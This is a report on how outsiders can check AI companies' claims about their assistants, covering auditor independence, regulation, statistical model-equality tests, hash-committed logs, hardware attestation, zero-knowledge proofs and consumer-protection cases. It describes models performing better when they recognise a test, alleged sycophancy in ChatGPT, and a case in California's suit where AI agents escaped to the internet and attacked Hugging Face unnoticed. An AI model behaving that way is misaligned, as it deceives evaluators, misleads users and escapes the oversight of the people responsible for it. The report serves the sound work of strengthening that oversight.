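Taking no fee removes only part of the pressure on a reviewer. METR says that AI companies have given it access to models, and tokens to run them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked a report could stop providing both. The UK institute is publicly funded, but it also needs companies to give it access to unreleased models. Even an honest reviewer in this position may be cautious, as METR's account of its own judgment calls shows.

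The power to choose the reviewer can matter as much as the fee. X replaced an auditor whose findings it had rejected, and an AI company that relies on voluntary reviews can choose not to invite a critic back. One solution is to give the choice to someone other than the managers. At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted with some disappointment that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes a public "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would have the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

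The most useful publication arrangement would let the reviewer publish its conclusions without the company's approval and let the company remove only specified secrets. The reviewer would mark every removal and say whether it affected the conclusions. METR's four-company pilot came close to allowing publication without approval, but not to marking every removal. A reviewer should also be able to announce that a company has withdrawn, since otherwise the public will hear mainly about the reviews that went well.

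### What the law requires

AI-specific laws have mostly made companies disclose more without requiring anyone to check what they disclose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also requires companies to tell the state about serious safety incidents, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

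New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require an outside audit of the policies.

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security promise to test their models for severe risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company chooses the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

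The code therefore calls for outsiders to test models, but not to verify everything a company says about them. An auditor who tried to verify all those claims would also have trouble finding a standard to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but set few requirements for what the policies must achieve. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its policy and still have no legal basis for calling the policy too weak.

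### Severe risks and ordinary mistakes

Nearly all of this work concerns disasters. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low, but that doesn't show how often Claude gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote. The Frontier Model Forum's report explicitly leaves out general tests of performance. The California and New York laws also focus mainly on catastrophes and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the EU's code partly covers.

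*Frontier AI Auditing* has a wider scope, and lists false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent. But it too concentrates on severe harm. When it compared its list of risks with 300 recent incidents in a public database, it left out cases without very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a book about machine learning. Using scarce expertise on the worst dangers is sensible, but it means that reviewers with inside access are least likely to look for the errors that most users will meet.

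In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's tests included factual questions. Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of them, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more errors. The questions were hard and chosen to provoke mistakes. The two companies are also direct competitors, so neither was a disinterested judge.

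The methods would work just as well on everyday accuracy. For example, a reviewer with AAL-2 access could check OpenAI's published error rate for GPT-5 thinking by reading the grader's instructions, drawing a fresh sample from the logs and repeating the measurement. This would probably take a few months and cost roughly $1 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

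## Technical proof of which model was tested

A reviewer who repeated OpenAI's measurement from scratch would still have to trust that the tested model is the one ChatGPT's users get, and that nobody had edited the logs. The models can differ without any intent to deceive, because a company may update its model or send some requests to a cheaper one when demand is high. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also considers the case where a company charges for a large model but secretly runs a smaller or compressed one.

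Some tools for checking which model was tested are ready to use and need few resources, while others need special hardware or a lot of computing. Only statistical tests work without the company's cooperation.

### Names, hashes and logs

The simplest tool is a version identifier, a dated model name that developers can often request through the API. A tester can then report which version they requested. But the company controls which model runs under that name, and Kirgis and colleagues found that behavior can change while the name stays the same.

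A cryptographic hash is harder to fake. It is a short code that a public procedure calculates from a file of any size, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a widely used procedure, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two different files with the same hash.

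Suppose a company keeps a log of its assistant's answers in October, and one line records that a reviewer marked an answer about Ohio's voting deadline as wrong. On 1 November the company publishes the log's hash and nothing else. In January it gives the log to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has altered a character since 1 November. If someone had changed "wrong" to "right" in December, the codes would differ. The public, meanwhile, has learned nothing about what users asked. (If the whole file were just the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so companies add a long random number before hashing and reveal it later.)

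The company can also reveal single answers without revealing the rest of the log. To do this, it builds a Merkle tree: it hashes each answer to get a code, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats until one code is left. If the log holds 100 million answers, the company can prove that one of them was there by showing that answer and 27 codes. An auditor could pick a random sample after the company had published the final code, and see only the answers in the sample. The same method would lock in a company's error flags in advance, which is necessary for an honest estimate of its catch rate.

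But a matching hash doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the company deleted the wrong answers about Ohio on 31 October, before it calculated the hash, the auditor would still find a match. The company could also hash two versions of the log and later show the auditor the more flattering one, so for each period it has to publish a single hash that it can't later remove.

Users could help detect omissions if the company gave them a way to check that their own conversations were in the log. If 1% of answers were missing and 500 randomly chosen users each looked for one answer, the chance that all 500 would find theirs would be below 1%. The check works only if the company can't predict who will look.

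Models can be hashed too. A model is mostly a huge file of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama and hash them. A company with a closed model could publish the hash of its weights, but users would have no way to check that the answers they see came from those weights.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A tester who has a trusted copy of a model can send the same questions to the copy and to a company's API, then check whether the answers look alike. Since the same model can give different answers to the same question, the tester has to compare a sample of answers from each.

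*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers position by position and counts the matches. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API, but an answer from the copy and one from the API match in only 9. The distance between the samples is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It should be close to zero if the same model wrote all the answers. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and recalculate the distance each time. If only four shuffles give 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

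The table gives some detection rates for this test with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last row is from Cai and colleagues, who tried the same method against a company that is trying to avoid detection.

| What the API really runs | How often the test detects it |
|---|---|
| A model from a different family | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B instead of the much larger Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
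| A compressed or watermarked copy | 77% (median) |
| The right model for 80% of answers, a compressed copy for 20% | About 5%, no better than chance |

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven, including all four of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. One of Perplexity's versions differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together didn't see the results before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

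A detectable difference doesn't mean that a company cheated, since it may have set up the software badly. Nor does it mean that the company's answers were worse, because the distance between two versions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks.

Cai and colleagues report more discouraging results. On smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time, even when the company used a compressed model for every answer. Software that learns to recognize a model's style did no better than chance at telling compressed copies from originals, although an earlier study had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart. Compression also barely changed scores on ordinary tests. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a common knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A company can also watch for well-known test questions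 and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, which shift when the model's weights change even slightly. This test only works if the company reveals those probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave them for the 20 most likely options at each step, while Anthropic's gave none.

Newer tests try to close some of these gaps. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per question from the API and about 100 from the trusted copy, so the company sees no suspicious repetition. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test of resellers that covers 16 models and also estimates what share of the answers comes from a substitute model.

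Outsiders, however, have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude to compare against. They can compare the API's answers with the app's, which would help in disputes like the one over Claude's voting answers, or with the API's own answers from a few months earlier. But a difference between the app and the API could come from hidden instructions or search tools instead of a different model. Finding no difference in 250 answers is also weak evidence that the models are the same, since a test of that size misses many real changes.

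### Hardware that signs its results

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software in the sealed area and signs a statement of what is running, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

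*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a sealed area of a computer to tie a test score to a model. The auditor loads encrypted questions and a test program into the sealed area, and the company loads its encrypted model. Neither sees the other's secrets, so the company can't train its model on the questions. The sealed area runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The statement then goes into a public log. When a user later asks a question, another sealed area confirms that it has loaded a model with the same hash and signs the answer, so the user knows that the answer came from the model that earned the score.

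Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with $0.12 on a GPU. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the original scored 58.9%. The signed score therefore applied only to the compressed copy. Schnabl and colleagues suggest also attesting that the copy was made from the original, but this wouldn't make their scores equal.

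GPUs with sealed areas remove most of the slowdown from attestation. When Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model on an Nvidia GPU of this kind, attestation slowed it by less than 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, even though they no longer have to trust the AI company, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. A test could run on several manufacturers' chips so that outsiders could choose which manufacturer to trust, but then a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model. Someone also has to inspect the hashed software, because a chip will sign a statement about a test even if the test is bad.

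Apple already uses attestation in a consumer product. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple publishes hashes of the server software, and a device sends its request only to a server that can show a matching hash. But Apple built this system to protect privacy and doesn't appear to attach test scores to the models.

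### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it computed a model's answer correctly without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a hash of the weights. It then rewrites the model as a long list of equations that link the question, the weights, every intermediate result and the answer. It uses these equations to produce a short proof that it knows weights that match the hash and satisfy every equation. Producing a valid proof for a false result is practically impossible, and the guarantee relies on mathematics, so outsiders don't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

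*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies this to test scores. The company publishes each of the model's answers with a proof, and anyone can check that all the proofs contain the same hash and count the correct answers. With one more proof, the company could reveal only the final score. Users could later pick an answer they had received and demand proof that it came from the same weights.

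The largest language model tested had only 250,000 weights. Proving one token took 46 minutes, so 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken a month on one machine.

Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't check that a response came from the model the developer names. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve to address this problem. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have the same problem, because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system from the same month. The table also includes an older system, zkLLM, using the speed reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight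 Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Number of weights | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
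| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches |

Proving every answer would still be far too expensive. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the same model. But proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the computing bill. If a company used a substitute model for 5% of its answers, outsiders who demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen past answers would have a better than 99% chance of catching it.

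Proving a test score takes even less computation, since a company has to do it only once per model. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take less than eight hours on one GPU. Solberg explains that FlashProve suits multiple choice because it checks only one token of output by default. A looser option covers whole replies, but it doesn't check the random choice of words, and it accepts a reply that the company has cut short.

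Sable covers the whole reply, including its random choices, for 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would reveal a closed model's weights completely, so Sable is suitable only for open models.

Both systems also prove the calculations of a modified copy of the model, not the original. Assistants normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can vary with the hardware and the number of requests running together. Proofs need exact whole numbers, so the developers convert the model first. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the original 14% of the time, and FlashProve's copy of Llama differs 7% to 9% of the time, depending on the text. Test scores change much less. Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a knowledge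 test. A company could avoid the mismatch by giving users the whole-number version, but the quality would be somewhat lower.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the assistant's software unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of what it computed, allowing for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because with the default settings a company could do nearly half of the computation wrong, or substitute nearly half of the words, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work. The main results are for models far smaller than those used by leading assistants.

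In *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. Its developers tested it on Meta's model and don't promise that their paper, formal proofs and running code match. No company appears to use such proofs on a deployed assistant yet. South and colleagues point out that even a perfect proof would be only as useful as the test behind it. For example, a company could prove a score of 99% on questions its model had seen in training.

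### When a model recognizes a test

Even if a proof shows that the tested and deployed models are identical, the model may behave differently in tests, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Test questions often look like exams, scenarios can be suspiciously tidy, and a tester's account usually has no history. METR raised this problem as one of its objections to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

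If a company sent test questions to a better model than the one the public uses, proofs for randomly chosen everyday answers would expose the switch, because the hashes wouldn't match. These proofs wouldn't expose a model that recognizes tests and does better on them, because the same model produces every answer and all the hashes match. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of medicine questions wrong when they read like an exam, but 4% wrong when a worried parent types half a sentence. The company could publish a valid proof of the 1% error rate even though parents would still get wrong answers 4% of the time.

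The best remedy is to grade answers the assistant has already given to real users. If the company publishes a hash of its log and the auditor then draws a random sample, neither the company nor the model could have singled out the graded answers in advance. The auditor should grade the original answers instead of asking the questions again, since an old date or a missing chat history could reveal the test. A model that treated every conversation as a possible test would not be a problem, because it would perform as well for real users as it does in tests.

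An auditor could compare the model's error rate on a sample of real users' questions with its error rate on test questions about the same subjects. A large gap would show that the test score was a poor guide to the accuracy users get. It wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, because users' questions may be harder or vaguer.

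## Claims tested by regulators and courts

Most of these technical checks work only if the company cooperates. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over its records, and US regulators can also demand the evidence behind an advertisement. They have used these powers against a few companies that advertised the accuracy of AI products. In 2026 ten US states sued OpenAI, partly over its statements about safety.

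### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it. In its 1984 policy statement on the subject, the FTC calls this evidence a "reasonable basis".

Under this rule, the FTC doesn't have to prove that a claim is false. If a company advertises that its assistant answers 99% of medical questions correctly, the FTC can ask for the test behind the figure. If the company ran no test before the advertisement appeared, it has broken the law even if the figure is correct.

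The FTC requires a company's evidence to match its claim, so a company that says "tests prove" something needs tests that prove it. If an advertisement doesn't mention any particular evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* explains that safety claims need scientific evidence. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can if the company made an unsupported claim after receiving this notice.

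The rule does little for readers directly, because the company has to show its evidence to the FTC but not to them.

### Objective claims and puffery

The rule covers objective claims, which evidence could show to be true or false, but not puffery. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a law firm's guide, defines puffery as statements that nobody could prove either way or that are too exaggerated for anyone to believe. The FTC (1983) generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it considers their context. It once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in a television antenna advertisement because it made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable.

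The table applies this distinction to some claims by AI companies. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of them, so the middle column gives this report's own judgment. The two OpenAI claims come from the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company.

| Claim | Likely status | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis offers "hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Objective | Tests showing that the cited cases exist and, if lawyers would expect it, that they support the answers |
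| ChatGPT agent beats people at realistic data science tasks "by a significant margin" | Objective | The tasks, and the scores of the people and the model |
| Amazon continually audits Alexa's systems for blocking inaccurate content | Objective, but only about a process | Records of the audits |
| Alexa's answers have to meet Amazon's "high accuracy bar" | Mostly puffery | Perhaps proof that some minimum standard exists |
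| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Probably puffery | Probably none |

Companies are also responsible for what their advertisements imply to a reasonable customer. LexisNexis's defense is that it promised only working links. That defense would be weak if most lawyers took the phrase as a promise of accurate answers. Amazon has a better defense because it made its statements to reporters, and the FTC wrote the reasonable-basis rule for advertising.

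### Workado's 98%

The FTC applied the rule to an AI product's accuracy in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy on text from all kinds of AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that in independent testing, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time.

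In its announcement, the FTC didn't give the number of texts, but the gap is too wide for a small sample to explain. Even with only 100 texts, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

Workado told customers that it had developed its AI content detector using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material. According to Covington's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged that the training material was only academic abstracts and ChatGPT text. CyberScoop reports that Workado hadn't built or trained the model but had taken it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Such a detector might do well on academic abstracts, but that wouldn't be evidence that it works on blog posts.

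Workado settled, and the FTC later made the order final. The company can't advertise how accurate its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the claim. It also has to keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC.

### A hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses AI to summarize patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Both thresholds are the same number, so a hospital would have needed to know how the company defined each rate to understand what either one meant.

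To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, a company needs about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without a severe error. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to draw such a sample, but somebody would have had to check the sample against the patients' records. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the 5.4 million summaries would contain about 54 severe errors.

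The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they broke the state's consumer protection law. Pieces signed an agreement with the state in September 2024. The company paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and said it stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports.

When Pieces advertises a metric, it must now either explain what the metric means and how the company calculates it (Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* summarizes the terms) or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces must also tell customers what kind of data it used to train its products, what the products' limitations are, and which uses could harm patients. The agreement lasts five years, although the state can end it after one if Pieces asks, the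 company told HIPAA Journal.

Texas doesn't appear to have published its own error rate, so outsiders still don't know whether Pieces' figure was right. But the new terms are useful because a hospital that knows how Pieces defines severe hallucinations and looks for them can check a sample of its own summaries and see whether it gets a similar result.

### The Alexa recordings

In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of deceiving parents and other Alexa users about deleting their data, and of breaking the federal law on children's privacy. Amazon had told users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data, and had told parents that they could delete their children's. The FTC alleged that when parents asked, Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them (FTC).

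Parents could not have discovered the remaining copies by testing Alexa, because the copies were on Amazon's computers. The government could demand Amazon's internal records and check the company's claims against them.

Amazon denied breaking the law and said that it continuously audits its deletion controls. The audits could be real and the FTC's allegations still true, because Amazon might have started the audits after the problem was discovered, or audited some databases and missed others. Amazon made a similar statement later that year about Alexa's false answers on the 2020 election.

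In July 2023 a federal court entered an order that both sides had agreed to. The order required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete the profiles of children who no longer used Alexa, Schuster (2023) reports. The FTC could seek a fine for a first offense because the children's privacy law allows it. The case is the best example so far of a regulator checking a company's process claim about an AI assistant, but it concerned data, not the accuracy of Alexa's answers.

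### Ten states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026), the state's main accusation is that OpenAI knowingly marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The state also argues that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT for running a farm, managing health care and fixing cars without mentioning in the advertisements that it can be wrong, and accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Florida law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

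Florida's evidence on accuracy comes largely from outsiders. The state cites court sanctions against lawyers who filed invented cases, a Washington Post review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, and the news study by the EBU and the BBC. The state claims in its complaint that around 45% of questions about world events put to AI chatbots "produce errors and misrepresent news content". This overstates the study's finding, because the 45% also counted problems such as poor sourcing. In the study, 20% of ChatGPT's answers had a significant factual inaccuracy, which is still a bad result for a product that OpenAI advertises as reliable.

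OpenAI can reply that it tells users in its terms not to rely on the accuracy of its models' output. That defense may not help much, because the FTC has long taken the view that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading advertisement, and state consumer laws often follow the FTC's approach.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They seek court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, but that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).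 "Industry-leading" may be puffery, but OpenAI might have to defend the phrase if parents took it as a factual comparison with other products.

California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to testing a process claim about AI safety. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments. In July, AI agents running on some of those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of this only when Hugging Face told it.

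If this is accurate, it is strong evidence against a claim of close monitoring, because a company watching its models closely should have noticed. California will still have to show what OpenAI promised and that its words were likely to mislead people. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even a regulator with legal powers may not get the records quickly.

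No court appears to have decided any of these ten cases yet.

### The attorneys general's request for audits

On 9 December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general sent a letter to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers (those that flatter users or encourage false beliefs). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Apple among the recipients.

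In their letter, the state attorneys general asked the companies to test models before release, show users a permanent on-screen warning, and name the executives responsible, among other requests (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025). They also asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review (PYMNTS). The auditors, who could be academics or civil society groups, would examine models before release without retaliation from the company and publish their findings without its approval (Storyboard18).

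These terms are stronger than those of most voluntary reviews, including METR's of four companies. But the letter had no legal force, and it is unclear how the companies answered. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who signed the letter, was evidently not satisfied, since he sued OpenAI less than six months later.

### Twenty million conversations

A copyright case has led to the largest known handover of an AI assistant's logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT had told users. The two sides first discussed a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, out of the tens of billions OpenAI had. The sample excluded API customers and users of the business and education versions of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User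 Logs* (2025).

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that disclosing them would invade its users' privacy. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations. A selection would have shown them examples of copying, but they needed the whole sample to work out how common it was.

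In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the full sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. She reasoned that conversations that didn't contain the publishers' content could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

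Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: the sample was a tiny fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the conversations. The protective order matters because people can reveal who they are in the text of a conversation, as AOL's users did in their searches.

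Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million outputs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text. Experts could estimate the filter's effect by comparing logs from before and after its installation.

These orders make it harder for an AI company to argue that privacy prevents it from giving outsiders any sample of its logs. The publishers suing OpenAI got 20 million conversations, while an auditor measuring an error rate might need only a few thousand.

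The public can't use the copyright sample to learn how accurate ChatGPT is. Its newest conversations date from 2024, before GPT-5, and the protective order prevents the publishers' experts from using the logs for an unrelated study. The publishers also had to sue to get the logs. The judges weighed privacy against the needs of that case, and a researcher without a case can't ask for the same order.

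### What the cases leave undecided

Every case that produced a result on a company's claims ended in a settlement. The FTC alleged that Workado's detector was inaccurate, Texas alleged that Pieces' stated error rate was wrong, and the government alleged that Amazon kept data it had promised to delete. No judge or jury ruled on whether these allegations were true. Companies often settle because it is cheaper than a trial, so a settlement is weaker evidence of deception than a verdict. The 53% accuracy figure in the Workado case is still useful evidence because it came from a test.

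Lawsuits are also slow. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the final order for the 20 million conversations came more than two years later. By then the newest conversation was 14 months old.

Regulators have to choose their cases, and the two about advertised accuracy figures involved small companies that had given an exact number. A vaguer claim, like Amazon's about Alexa, gives a regulator much less to test. I think the worst side effect of the reasonable-basis rule is that a cautious lawyer may advise a company to replace "98% accurate" with "highly accurate". Regulators could reduce this problem by pursuing more of the claims that vague advertisements imply.

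### Limits on forced reporting

A law could require every company to publish its error rate, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak. The reasonable-basis rule mostly avoids this problem because it requires evidence only from companies that make claims.

A 2022 California law required large social media platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated them. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The judges applied the strictest constitutional test because they thought a company can't say what it counts as hate speech without taking a position on a controversial subject.

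In February 2025 California settled with X Corp., and the two sides agreed to a declaration that the law's main reporting provisions are unconstitutional (quoted in California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*). Platforms still have to publish their terms of service, but Goldman (2025), in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, doubts that anyone will benefit from what is left of the law. The EU requires much more detailed reports from X and has fined it for other breaches of its transparency rules.

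California requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI, and he examined the law more closely than courts have usually examined disclosure rules.

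xAI appealed, and much depends on which test the appeals court chooses. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that dictate what someone must say, and few such laws survive it. They are more lenient about commercial speech. They are most lenient when a law only makes a company disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, as a food label does. A July 2026 brief in the appeal, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), asks for this easiest test.

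A law on assistants' error rates would probably be legally safest if it required companies to report facts that can be checked against official records. A company could report how often its assistant gave the wrong voter registration deadline without expressing an opinion. To report how often the assistant spread "election misinformation", the company would first have to decide what counts as misinformation, which is close to what the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* wouldn't let California require.

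## A report on an AI assistant that outsiders could check

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed plan so far for what AI companies should report, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. It proposes that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants, publish regular reports like those of social media companies.

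The better social media reports already followed three of the plan's six principles by putting the information in one place, giving it a predictable structure, and adding enough context for readers to interpret it. But social media companies mostly chose the contents themselves, used different formats, and often didn't explain how they calculated their figures. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also want someone other than the company to choose the contents, and every company to report the same items and publish its methods. If a company withholds an item, it should leave the field empty in the report and say why.

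Two of the practices the paper borrows would be useful for reporting errors. One is Facebook's random sampling, which developers could use to estimate the total number of violations, including those they don't detect. The other is drug safety reporting, in which doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must pass on any reports they receive. The FDA's database had more than 27 million reports by September 2023, and the paper suggests that AI will need something similar.

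The plan's main weakness is that none of its six principles requires a company to let anyone check its figures. A company could follow all six and still publish a false error rate. The paper itself criticizes social media companies for rarely giving outsiders enough access to confirm their figures.

### What companies have adopted since

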